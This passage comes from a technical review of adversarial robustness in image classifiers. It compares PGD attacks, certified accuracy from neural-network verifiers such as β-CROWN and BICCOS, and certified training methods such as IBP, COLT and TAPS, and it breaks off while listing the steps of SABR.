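| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The same calculation gives 12% for the fully connected network with PGD training, close to the figure in the first row. The results in the other rows may not apply to adversarially trained networks, because certified training may shape the loss differently, but they are a reason for caution about the usual MNIST limit of 0.3.

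The misses were concentrated among images whose nearest adversarial example was only just inside the limit. PGD finds an adversarial example only if gradient ascent from its starting point leads to one. When the nearest adversarial example is close to the image, adversarial examples usually fill more of the allowed region, so more starting points lead to them.

Suppose the attacker controls one pixel, which can change by up to 0.1 in either direction, and PGD reaches an error only from starting points above 0.06. A random start then succeeds 20% of the time, and at least one of ten starts succeeds 89% of the time. With 784 pixels, the useful starting points can be such a tiny part of the region that restarts hardly help. Carlini and colleagues saw something similar on their small network. Random steps before the attack made little difference, but one small step towards the true nearest adversarial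 example let the attack find it.

Distance from the limit is only part of the explanation. When Tjeng and colleagues compared images with the same minimum distortion, PGD still did worse against the networks trained for larger limits. They also warned that someone could exploit the weakness to make a network look robust under PGD when it isn't, by training it so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the limit.

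*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) trains networks with a penalty that enlarges the regions in which they are linear. This makes the exact minimum distortion easy to compute for many images, so an attack's result can be checked against it. For one traffic-sign network, the exact minimum in the ℓ2 norm could be computed for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. The distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was usually close to the minimum, but it could be badly wrong for any single image. It was at least 10% too large for 18.5% of the test set and at least 20% too large for 9.1%.

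### Proofs from ranges that don't overlap

Two networks can be compared without knowing the exact robust accuracy of either. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If an adversarially trained network's certified accuracy is higher than a standard network's accuracy under attack, the adversarially trained network is provably more robust on those images.

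*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* reports seven such comparisons in the ℓ∞ norm, each on the first 1,000 test images. The datasets include Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a collection of German traffic signs. The networks either have a single hidden layer of 1,024 units or are convolutional. The researchers combined several attacks to get the upper bounds and two verifiers to get the lower bounds, limiting the slower verifier to two minutes per image. Each range below runs from certified accuracy to accuracy under attack.

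| Dataset and limit | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training | Proven gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | One hidden layer | 0–7.0% | 1.0–90.0% | none |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Convolutional | 0–26.0% | 0–97.0% | none |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | One hidden layer | 0% | 4.5–70.5% | 4.5 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Convolutional | 0–4.0% | 27.0–78.5% | 23.0 points |
| Traffic signs, 4/255 | One hidden layer | 23.0–39.0% | 51.5–65.5% | 12.5 points |
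| Traffic signs, 4/255 | Convolutional | 0.5–37.0% | 19.0–70.5% | none |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Convolutional | 0–9.0% | 11.5–47.5% | 2.5 points |

Adversarial training is provably better in four of the seven comparisons. In the other three the ranges overlap, but there may still be a gain, because the verifiers failed on most images for the adversarially trained networks. The proven gains are minimums, and on CIFAR-10 the true gain could be anywhere from 2.5 to 47.5 points.

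Including the results of Tjeng and colleagues removes the overlap for the convolutional MNIST networks. Their PGD-trained network, which has a similar design of two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, has a true robust accuracy of at least 92.79% at the same limit, while the standard network in the table has at most 26.0%. The two studies trained their networks differently, and the penalty on large weights may explain part of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all 67 points.

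In the ℓ2 norm, the ranges overlap in all seven comparisons. The integer-programming verifier timed out on almost every image in this norm, so the researchers had to use a faster, incomplete verifier.

Incomplete verifiers are often too imprecise to confirm that adversarial training makes networks more robust. On ten MNIST images, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that certified lower bounds on minimum distortion were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances PGD found, for both standard and adversarially trained networks. An error of that size could hide the whole effect that Carlini and colleagues measured. If a verifier's bound for their adversarially trained network were five times too small, it would fall from 0.165 to 0.033, below the standard network's 0.039. *Cascading Robustness Verification* likewise describes PGD-trained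 networks that do well under complete verifiers, though common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs.

This makes it hard to interpret one of the few results for image changes that aren't defined by pixel limits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested MNIST networks against shearing, which slants a digit sideways, using a generative model that had learned how sheared digits look. At the larger of two limits, certified accuracy was 73.8% with PGD training and 37.0% with invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features that work across different environments. At the smaller limit, the figures were almost equal, at 91.0% and 91.4%. The work concludes that the network trained with invariant risk minimisation is much less robust. But certified accuracy is only a lower bound, so that network may be harder to verify rather than less robust.

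### The distribution of minimum distortion

An average distance or the accuracy at one limit can hide wide variation between images. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured each image's "critical ε", the largest limit at which a verifier can prove that the network's answer stays correct. This value is just below the minimum adversarial distortion. They tested limits in steps of 0.002, allowed an hour for each proof attempt, and included only images that the network classified correctly.

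The first experiments used 12 MNIST networks, all with standard training, and 100 test images. The mean critical ε ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the networks. Which network was more robust often depended on the perturbation limit. On training images, one network was robust for 100% of images at a limit of 0.012 and another for 93%, but at 0.04 the figures were 49% and 66%.

Which images were fragile also varied between networks. Bosman and colleagues compared the order of fragility using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same on two networks and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.39 on test images. A digit that is easy to attack on one network may therefore be fairly safe on another, which is one more reason to be careful with results from ten images.

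For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found the values consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are much larger. If that held in general, a small sample would be enough to estimate a network's robustness at any limit. But when Bosman and colleagues repeated the test on five of the networks with 400 other images, the results no longer supported a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples. Alternatively, the 100 images in the first test may have been too few to reveal a poor fit.

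They then took the networks with the lowest and highest median from the first experiment and trained new versions with FGSM at a limit of 0.2 and with PGD at 0.3. This comes closest to repeating the 2017 experiment, but it used larger networks and about 100 test images instead of ten, and it measured the distance to the nearest error of any kind. The last column below counts misclassified images as having a distance of zero.

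| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Correct among the 100 images | Mean critical ε | Mean with errors as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 hidden units | Standard | 75.7% | 81 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 512 hidden units | FGSM | 91.0% | 89 | 0.174 | 0.155 |
| 512 hidden units | PGD | 80.2% | 77 | 0.268 | 0.206 |
| About 3,000 hidden units | Standard | 94.1% | 93 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| About 3,000 hidden units | FGSM | 97.8% | 100 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
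| About 3,000 hidden units | PGD | 78.2% | 77 | 0.290 | 0.223 |

PGD training increased the mean critical ε by a factor of 8.6 for the smaller network and 4.0 for the larger one. The verifier failed at some limits for about a third of the PGD-trained networks' images, but these figures are still nearly exact because the average gap between the largest limit proved safe and the smallest with a known adversarial example was only 0.003.

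The factor of 8.6 is probably due more to the standard network than to adversarial training, because 75.7% is a very poor accuracy for MNIST. The larger network is a fairer test, but its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 78.2% under PGD training. Leaving out misclassified images therefore favours the PGD-trained network, since the images it gets wrong are likely to be the difficult ones. Counting misclassified images as zero lowers the factor from 4.0 to 3.3. The 2017 experiment also gave a factor of 3.3 over all 90 cases, but the two studies measured different distances.

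On this stricter measure, FGSM and PGD training tie at 0.223 for the larger network, but the two resulting networks differ greatly in robustness. Under a PGD attack at 0.3, the FGSM-trained network kept 15.4% accuracy and the PGD-trained one 63.2%. At 0.2, the figures were 64.7% and 68.0%. The FGSM-trained network is moderately robust on nearly every image, while the PGD-trained one misclassifies about a fifth of them without any attack and is very robust on most of the rest. PGD training did little for the most fragile images, raising the lowest critical ε among the larger network's test images only from 0.005 to 0.007.

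The results were less precise for convolutional networks, but they still show a clear gain for one MNIST network with about 8,000 units. With standard training, its mean critical ε was at least 0.127, and the nearest known adversarial examples were at an average distance of 0.143. PGD training with a limit of 0.3 raised the mean critical ε to at least 0.288, more than double 0.143. Accuracy on unaltered digits didn't fall (it was 98.6% before and 98.8% after), which suggests that robustness on MNIST doesn't require the large losses of accuracy in the table above. PGD training with a limit of 0.1 raised the lower bound only to 0.133, which doesn't prove a gain because it is still below 0.143.

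Bosman and colleagues also tested networks that classify traffic signs. For a fully connected network with six layers, the mean was at most 0.013 with standard training and at least 0.027 with PGD training. The gain remains if misclassified images are counted as zero. For a larger network, the ranges for the two training methods overlapped.

On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN could not reach a result at any perturbation limit for 62% of the images on a fully connected network and 47% on a convolutional one after PGD training. After standard training, the figures were 30% and 22%. Bosman and colleagues left these networks out of their comparison.

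## Why are larger adversarially trained networks hard to verify?

Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify mainly because they have many unstable ReLUs, units whose input can be negative or positive within the allowed region. A complete verifier may have to check both cases for each unit. Larger networks and larger perturbation limits tend to produce more unstable ReLUs, and PGD training does little to limit their number. Newer verifiers have almost closed the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for some small networks, but the most robust networks are far bigger than these.

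### Compared with what?

Two experiments seem to conflict on whether adversarial training makes verification easier. When Carlini and colleagues measured minimum distortions, Reluplex finished 81 of 90 searches on the adversarially trained network and 38 on the standard one. But Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took 135.74 seconds per image on an adversarially trained MNIST network, and 3.52 seconds on a network with the same architecture that had certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds in the loss.

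The results are compatible, because one experiment compared adversarial training with standard training and the other compared it with certified training. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports results for all three training methods on the same architecture, an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. An exact verifier ran for up to an hour on each image. "Proven errors" are images that the network misclassifies, either unaltered or after an allowed change that the verifier found.

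| Training | Limit ε | Proven errors | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.4% | 28.2% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Standard | 0.05 | 53.4% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.5% | 0% |

On this architecture, adversarial training makes a network much easier to verify than standard training does, but certified training makes it easier still. The undecided share for adversarial training rises quickly with the limit.

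This order doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, where Bosman and colleagues' verifier failed on more images after PGD training than after standard training. That may be because standard CIFAR-10 networks are so fragile that an attack finds adversarial examples for most images, and those images need no proof.

Carlini and colleagues couldn't explain why the adversarially trained network didn't take longer to verify. They had expected it to, because its adversarial examples were farther from the original images and Reluplex had to search larger regions. They wondered whether the network used its ReLUs' nonlinearity less, so they counted the ReLUs that switched between zero and positive on the way from each image to its adversarial example. The counts didn't differ significantly between the two networks.

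This doesn't rule the idea out. The nearest adversarial examples were about four times farther away on the adversarially trained network, so a similar number of switches over the whole distance means fewer within any fixed distance. The count also covered only two points in the region, whereas a verifier has to handle every ReLU that could switch anywhere in it.

### What takes the time

Tjeng and colleagues looked for the causes by counting unstable ReLUs. They also counted the labels that the verifier could rule out early. If the highest possible value of one logit is below the lowest possible value of another, the network can never choose the first label, and the verifier can ignore it. These are averages per image for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1:

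| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
| Convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Larger convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
| Two hidden layers | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer | Certified, semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312.4 s |

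A network with 546 unstable ReLUs has about 10¹⁶⁴ possible combinations of signs, compared with 10³⁶ for one with 121. The total number of ReLUs matters much less. The larger convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as the adversarially trained network above it in the table, but verifying it took only a third of the time. Unstable ReLUs don't fully explain the verification time, since the slowest network to verify in the table has only 298. The verifier couldn't rule out any labels for that network, and many of its weights were tiny but not zero, both of which slow the solver down.

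The number of search steps varies widely between images, which the averages don't show. For at least half of the images, the verifier reached an answer on the adversarially trained convolutional network without splitting any ReLUs. But 5% of the images took more than 3,500 steps, and 1% took more than 20,000. With certified training, 99% of the images took at most one step.

Certified training reduces the number of unstable ReLUs because each one tends to loosen the bound in the loss. PGD training lacks this pressure because a unit can switch sign somewhere in the region without changing the answer or raising the loss on the attacked image. The certified convolutional network had adapted closely to its training limit of 0.1. Its number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the limit went past 0.102, which didn't happen in the adversarially trained network.

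### Why adversarial training favours sparse weights

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) suggest one reason why adversarial training helps at all in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For a linear classifier, an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can shift the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against this attacker therefore penalises that sum, much as ℓ1 regularisation does, and ℓ1 regularisation tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

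For example, suppose the loss for a weight w is (w − 0.3)², which is lowest at w = 0.3. Adding a penalty of λ|w| moves the best value to 0.3 − λ/2, which reaches zero at λ = 0.6. With a penalty of λw² instead, the best value is 0.3/(1 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

Zero weights leave fewer terms in the equations an exact verifier has to solve. Smaller weights also give each unit a narrower range, so fewer units should be able to change sign. The argument that adversarial training makes weights sparse is exact only for linear networks, but Xiao and colleagues report that deep networks trained with PGD often learn sparse layers too. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, whose working filters had one non-zero weight each, is an extreme case.

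This effect is too weak by itself. Xiao and colleagues trained the 4,804-ReLU architecture with PGD at ε = 0.1 and tried to verify it on 100 images, allowing an hour for each. The verifier proved robustness for 19, found errors for 4, and ran out of time on the other 77. The network had about 1,518 unstable ReLUs per image. The adversarially trained network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had only 546, but its training also included ℓ1 regularisation. Their 135 seconds therefore understates how hard it is to verify a network trained with PGD alone.

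### Testing the causes by changing the training

Xiao and colleagues then added one change at a time to PGD training:

- ℓ1 regularisation.
- Weight pruning, which sets every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero.
- ReLU pruning, which replaces a ReLU with zero if fewer than 10% of training images activate it, and removes its nonlinearity if fewer than 10% leave it inactive.
- A penalty on unstable ReLUs, called the ReLU-stability loss.

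Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it. The first row covers 100 images with an hour each, and the others cover all 10,000 test images with two minutes each.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
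| + weight pruning | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + ReLU-stability loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

Accuracy under PGD hardly changed, while certified accuracy rose from 19% to 94%. The first network was probably about as robust as the last, but the verifier couldn't prove it.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the jump from 19% to 89% to sparse weights, but ℓ1 regularisation also removed two-thirds of the unstable ReLUs, so either change or both could explain it. Weight pruning is better evidence for the effect of sparsity, because it halved the solving time but barely changed the number of unstable ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues saw a similar effect on their slowest network. When they set 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero, the mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and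 the error on unaltered digits rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

### The ReLU-stability loss

For each ReLU, this penalty uses a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the unit's input:

penalty = −tanh(1 + l · u)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If l is −1 and u is 2, the ReLU is unstable and the penalty is 0.76. If l is 1 and u is 2, the ReLU is stable and the penalty is about −1. The penalty changes smoothly, so training can gradually push l and u to the same side of zero. Counting unstable ReLUs instead would give no useful gradient, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same.

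The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to run during training. It overestimates the ranges, so it labels some stable ReLUs as unstable, but it never misses an unstable one.

On MNIST, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster at limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. A stronger version at 0.1 cut the number of unstable ReLUs to 16% of what it was without the penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but clean accuracy was a point lower.

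The penalty costs much more on CIFAR-10:

| Limit | ReLU-stability loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | no | 64.6% | 51.6% | 45.5% | 360 |
| 2/255 | yes | 61.1% | 49.9% | 45.9% | 234 |
| 8/255 | no | 50.7% | 31.3% | 7.1% | 666 |
| 8/255 | yes | 40.5% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 54 |

At 8/255, the penalty nearly triples certified accuracy, but it lowers clean accuracy by ten points and may well make the network less robust. The verifier found enough adversarial examples to show that true robust accuracy is at most 22.7% with the penalty, whereas without it the figure could be anywhere from 7.1% to 31.3%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than a robust MNIST classifier. If so, making a network easy to verify means removing some of the unstable ReLUs that help make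 it accurate.

Even with this penalty, their larger MNIST network, which had six layers instead of three, was harder to verify at ε = 0.3. It had higher accuracy under PGD than the smaller network (93.3% against 92.1%) but much lower certified accuracy (59.6% against 80.7%). It had 251 unstable ReLUs per image, compared with about 102, and the verifier ran out of time on 24% of the images. At ε = 0.1, the larger network had only about 120 unstable ReLUs per image, and the verifier reached a result for every image it tried.

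### The convex relaxation barrier

Changing the training doesn't help verify a network that is already trained, so other researchers have tried to improve the verifiers. CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, one above and one below. The tightest convex shape around the ReLU's graph is a triangle, which has the same upper line but two lower ones, 0 and the ReLU's input z.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* proves that a family of methods, including CROWN, can't give a better bound than the exact solution of the problem relaxed with these triangles. This limit, called the convex relaxation barrier, is why CROWN failed on the harder of the two small examples given earlier.

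CROWN and similar methods only approximate the best triangle bound, so their poor results might have come from the approximation. To find out, the same study computed the best bound exactly, which took more than 22 years of processor time across a cluster of 1,000 machines. These are the results for the MNIST networks with two hidden layers at ε = 0.1:

| Training | Certified, fast triangle method | Certified, best triangle bound | Certified, exact verifier | Accuracy under PGD |
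|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| Certified | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best triangle bound added only about ten points and left most of the gap. Triangle bounds were nearly good enough for the network trained with certified training.

The errors also build up as a network grows. Each unstable ReLU adds error, and loose ranges in one layer loosen those in the next. Tjeng and colleagues found that the gap between fast lower bounds on minimum distortion and the true values was larger in deeper networks, even though these had only 20 units per layer.

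Besides using branch and bound, a verifier can get past the barrier by using more information about a single unit. The triangle depends only on the range of the unit's total input, but the ranges of the separate values that make up the total are also available and can give tighter constraints. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a fast method that uses a tighter single-unit relaxation and gave better results than the strongest possible triangle method.

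### Semidefinite bounds

A third approach keeps track of how units vary together. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, describe a ReLU with input z and output y by three constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y(y − z) ≤ 0.

The first two constraints mean that neither y nor y − z can be negative. Their product must be zero, so y equals either 0 or z. The verifier replaces each product of two values with a new variable and requires the table of all these products to be positive semidefinite, which is true of every table built from real values. Some tables that meet this condition don't come from real values, so the method is still incomplete.

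For example, take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and ask how large ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can be. The true maximum is 2, but the triangles allow 3. Call the ReLUs' inputs z₁ and z₂ and their outputs y₁ and y₂. Adding the third constraint for both units gives

y₁² + y₂² ≤ y₁z₁ + y₂z₂,

which means that the point (y₁, y₂) lies inside a circle whose diameter runs from (0, 0) to (z₁, z₂). Since z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂² ≤ 4, the radius is at most 1. The coordinates of the centre add up to x₁, which is at most 1, and moving a distance of 1 from the centre can raise the sum by at most √2. The total is therefore at most about 2.41, much closer to the truth than 3.

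Earlier semidefinite solvers would have needed about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 units. Dathathri and colleagues' solver uses memory that grows only linearly with the number of units, and it gives a valid bound whenever it is stopped. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, it achieved a certified accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 0.4% using linear bounds. The network's accuracy under PGD attack was 95.2%.

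The method did less well on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network with about 10,000 units had 53.0% accuracy under PGD and 39.6% certified accuracy, while one with about 20,000 units had 64.0% and 32.8%. The gap grew from 13 to 31 percentage points, and Dathathri and colleagues saw it grow further in early tests on still larger networks. The method was also slow, taking up to three hours on a GPU to rule out one wrong label for one image.

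### From β-CROWN to BICCOS

Branch and bound on GPUs was both faster and more accurate. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on the networks from the semidefinite study, and it usually took less than a minute per image.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, improved the search with a method called BICCOS. In ordinary branch and bound, a proof for one part of the region is no help with the others. BICCOS turns it into a constraint that applies everywhere. Suppose the verifier has proved that there is no adversarial example where ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive. With a variable a for each ReLU that is 1 if it is active and 0 if not, the verifier can add

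a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1

to all the remaining problems, because it no longer needs to consider cases where both are 0.

However, this constraint doesn't help in the rest of the same search. The other parts already have ReLU 1 active, or ReLU 1 inactive and ReLU 3 active, so they already satisfy it. BICCOS therefore checks whether the proof still works without some of the splits. If the proof only needs ReLU 3 to be inactive, the constraint becomes a₃ = 1, which can also tighten the bounds where ReLU 1 is active. BICCOS also starts with several short searches that split different ReLUs, so that constraints from one can help in another.

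The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under PGD for five adversarially trained networks, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. Networks labelled A have about 10,000 units and those labelled B about 20,000.

| Network | CROWN | Semidefinite | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A-Adv | 1.0% | 43.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, A-Adv | 35.5% | 39.6% | 44.0% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
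| CIFAR-10, A-Adv-4 | 41.5% | 40.0% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, B-Adv | 21.5% | 32.8% | 46.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, B-Adv-4 | 43.5% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

(Most columns cover the same 200 test images. Wang and colleagues copied the semidefinite figures from the earlier study, whose main tests used 500.)

The MNIST network's certified accuracy rose from 1.0% under CROWN to 75.5% without any change to its weights, so the low figure was due entirely to the verifier. For all three A networks, the true robust accuracy on these images is now known to within one percentage point, and the PGD estimates were almost correct.

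The two B networks have the same architecture, but BICCOS leaves a gap of 10.5 points for one and only 1.5 for the other. How a network was trained can therefore matter as much as its size.

### Verification under the ℓ2 norm

Success under the ℓ∞ norm hasn't carried over to the ℓ2 norm. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines the tightness of semidefinite bounds with the speed of CROWN. Under ℓ2 limits, its certified accuracy was close to accuracy under PGD in most tests, while that of β-CROWN and BICCOS was much lower. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (November 2026) reports certified accuracy 2 to 11.5 points higher than SDP-CROWN's for a similar amount of computation. With branch and bound added, its method certified more than three times as many images as β-CROWN or BICCOS on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which have the same names as the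 A networks above.

A likely reason is that CROWN and its successors give each unit a separate range, so they treat a layer's possible values as a box. An ℓ∞ region is a box, but an ℓ2 region is a ball, and in thousands of dimensions most of the box around a ball lies outside the ball.

### How far verifiers are from the most robust networks

The B networks have about 2 million parameters, while the WideResNet that leads the *RobustBench* ranking for CIFAR-10 has about 365 million and is usually tested at 8/255, four times the limit in the comparison above. The larger limit alone makes verification much harder. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments without the ReLU-stability loss, the network for 8/255 had almost twice as many unstable ReLUs as the one for 2/255, and the verifier could certify only 7.1% of images.

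Verifiers can handle some networks of intermediate size. Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on competition problems for image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters. It solved 125 CIFAR-100 problems, out of at most 168 that could be proved, and 140 TinyImageNet problems, out of at most 157. It solved a few more than β-CROWN on both. But these counts of benchmark problems don't measure certified accuracy on a test set, so they don't show how much of such a network's robustness a verifier could prove.

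## How can adversarial training and verification be combined during training?

Certified training uses a verifier's bounds in the training loss, which makes the finished network much easier to verify but less accurate. The best current methods reduce this drop in accuracy by mixing the bounds with PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, they reach about 65% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, but only about 36% at 8/255.

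Adversarial training and certified training both try to reduce the worst-case loss on each image, and they approximate it from opposite sides. An attack finds one allowed image with a high loss. The worst allowed image is at least as bad, so the loss in adversarial training is a lower bound. Certified training needs an upper bound, which it gets from the margins between the correct logit and the others. If mⱼ is the margin over wrong class j, the cross-entropy loss is

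L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)).

The loss rises whenever a margin falls. Replacing each margin with a verifier's lower bound therefore gives a loss at least as high as the true worst case:

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss.

Suppose there are two classes, PGD finds a margin of 2, and the smallest margin anywhere in the allowed region is 1.5. A crude verifier can show only that the margin is at least −4. The losses for these three values are 0.13, 0.20 and 4.02. The network is robust on this image, but certified training would treat the image as badly misclassified.

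### Training on interval bounds

The simplest certified training gets its bounds from interval arithmetic, which is usually called interval bound propagation (IBP) in this setting. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained networks with the loss

κ · L(clean image) + (1 − κ) · L(interval bounds).

They started with κ = 1, which is standard training, and slowly lowered it to 1/2. They also raised ε gradually from 0, and found that training needed this slow start. Training with a larger ε than the one used in testing often helped. For example, their best MNIST network for ε = 0.1 was trained with ε = 0.2.

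IBP training is fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD. An earlier certified method with tighter bounds, by Eric Wong and colleagues, took two minutes.

Interval bounds are very loose on most networks, but training can produce a network on which they are nearly exact. For IBP-trained networks, the table compares the share of test images that interval bounds alone can certify with the share that a much slower solver can certify.

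| Dataset and limit | Certified by intervals | Certified by the slower solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.6% | 32.0% |

By contrast, CROWN certified only 1% of images at ε = 0.3 for one of the adversarially trained MNIST networks in the previous section, even though it usually gives tighter bounds than intervals.

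The loss of accuracy can be severe. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255. The adversarially trained network had 48.5% clean accuracy and 30.0% accuracy under PGD. The IBP-trained network had 16.0% clean accuracy, 9.1% accuracy under PGD and 6.1% certified accuracy. It was the first network with meaningful certified accuracy on ImageNet, but the adversarially trained one was probably far more robust.

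### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In most experiments, tighter bounds have made training worse, although they should improve it because the loss would include fewer errors that no input actually causes. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) note in *Certified Training* that interval bounds, the least precise kind, consistently produced better results than tighter ones.

Nikola Jovanović and colleagues argue that this happens because tighter bounds are harder to optimise. With these bounds, a slight change in the weights can make the loss jump, and gradient descent works poorly when that happens. Suppose a verifier needs a straight line below a ReLU whose input z ranges from −1 to u. It uses the line 0 if u is less than 1, and the line z otherwise. When u grows from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower bound at z = −1 drops from 0 to −1. Interval bounds don't have this problem, because the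 ends of a ReLU's output range move continuously with the ends of its input range.

Another explanation, from Yuhao Mao and colleagues, is that IBP training makes the network's interval bounds tight, while training with other bounds does not. So the looseness of a method's bounds on an ordinary network is a poor guide to their looseness on a network trained with that method. This explanation fits the small differences in the table above and is compatible with Jovanović's, since training can adapt a network to the bounds only if gradient descent can make progress on them.

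But looser bounds are not always better. Gowal and colleagues' networks did worse than Wong's, which used tighter bounds, in one setting, CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found something similar in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* when they retuned CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the final bound. At 2/255 it reached 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for retuned IBP training. The best settings at 2/255 kept much of the CROWN bound until the end of training, while those at 8/255 kept almost none of it. Loose bounds may therefore help mainly when the perturbation limit is large.

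### Using attacks on part of the network

IBP training loses accuracy because it penalises the network for errors it doesn't make. In one small example from Müller and colleagues, the wrong logit is always at least 0.3 below the correct one, but the interval bound allows it to be 0.6 above. Training on that bound would keep changing the weights of a network that is already robust. In real networks the intervals widen quickly, because most linear layers multiply their width by 10 to 100.

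One way to limit this is to use bounds for only some of the layers. Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev did this in 2020 with a method called COLT, which works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Enclose all the values that the first layers can produce for the allowed images in a simple region.
2. Run PGD inside that region, looking for the values that the remaining layers handle worst.
3. Train the remaining layers on those values, with the first layers fixed.
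4. Move the boundary one layer deeper and repeat.

The region includes values that no allowed image can produce, and the attack may find these. Training on them still helps, because a verifier that uses the same region has to rule them out too. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods of this kind did well at small perturbation limits but worse in other settings.

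*TAPS* (2023) splits the network into two parts and trains them together. It computes interval bounds on the first part's output, then runs PGD within those bounds to find worst-case inputs to the second. Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.

The first part produces a box, but the second part trains on a single point in it, so the gradient has to pass from that point back to the edges of the box to train the first part. *TAPS* passes each coordinate's gradient to the nearer edge, and passes more of it the closer the coordinate is to that edge. If the gradient passed only when a coordinate lay exactly on an edge, a tiny movement of the point could switch it on or off.

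TAPS takes a lot of computation because it runs a separate attack for each class. By the formulas in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, if there are ten classes and ten attack steps, and each part of the network takes half of the computation, an update takes 56 times as long as in standard training, compared with 11 times for PGD training and twice for IBP training.

### A small box around the attack

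Müller and colleagues' own method, SABR, uses bounds for the whole network but only for part of the allowed region:

1. Run PGD on the image to find a point with a high loss.
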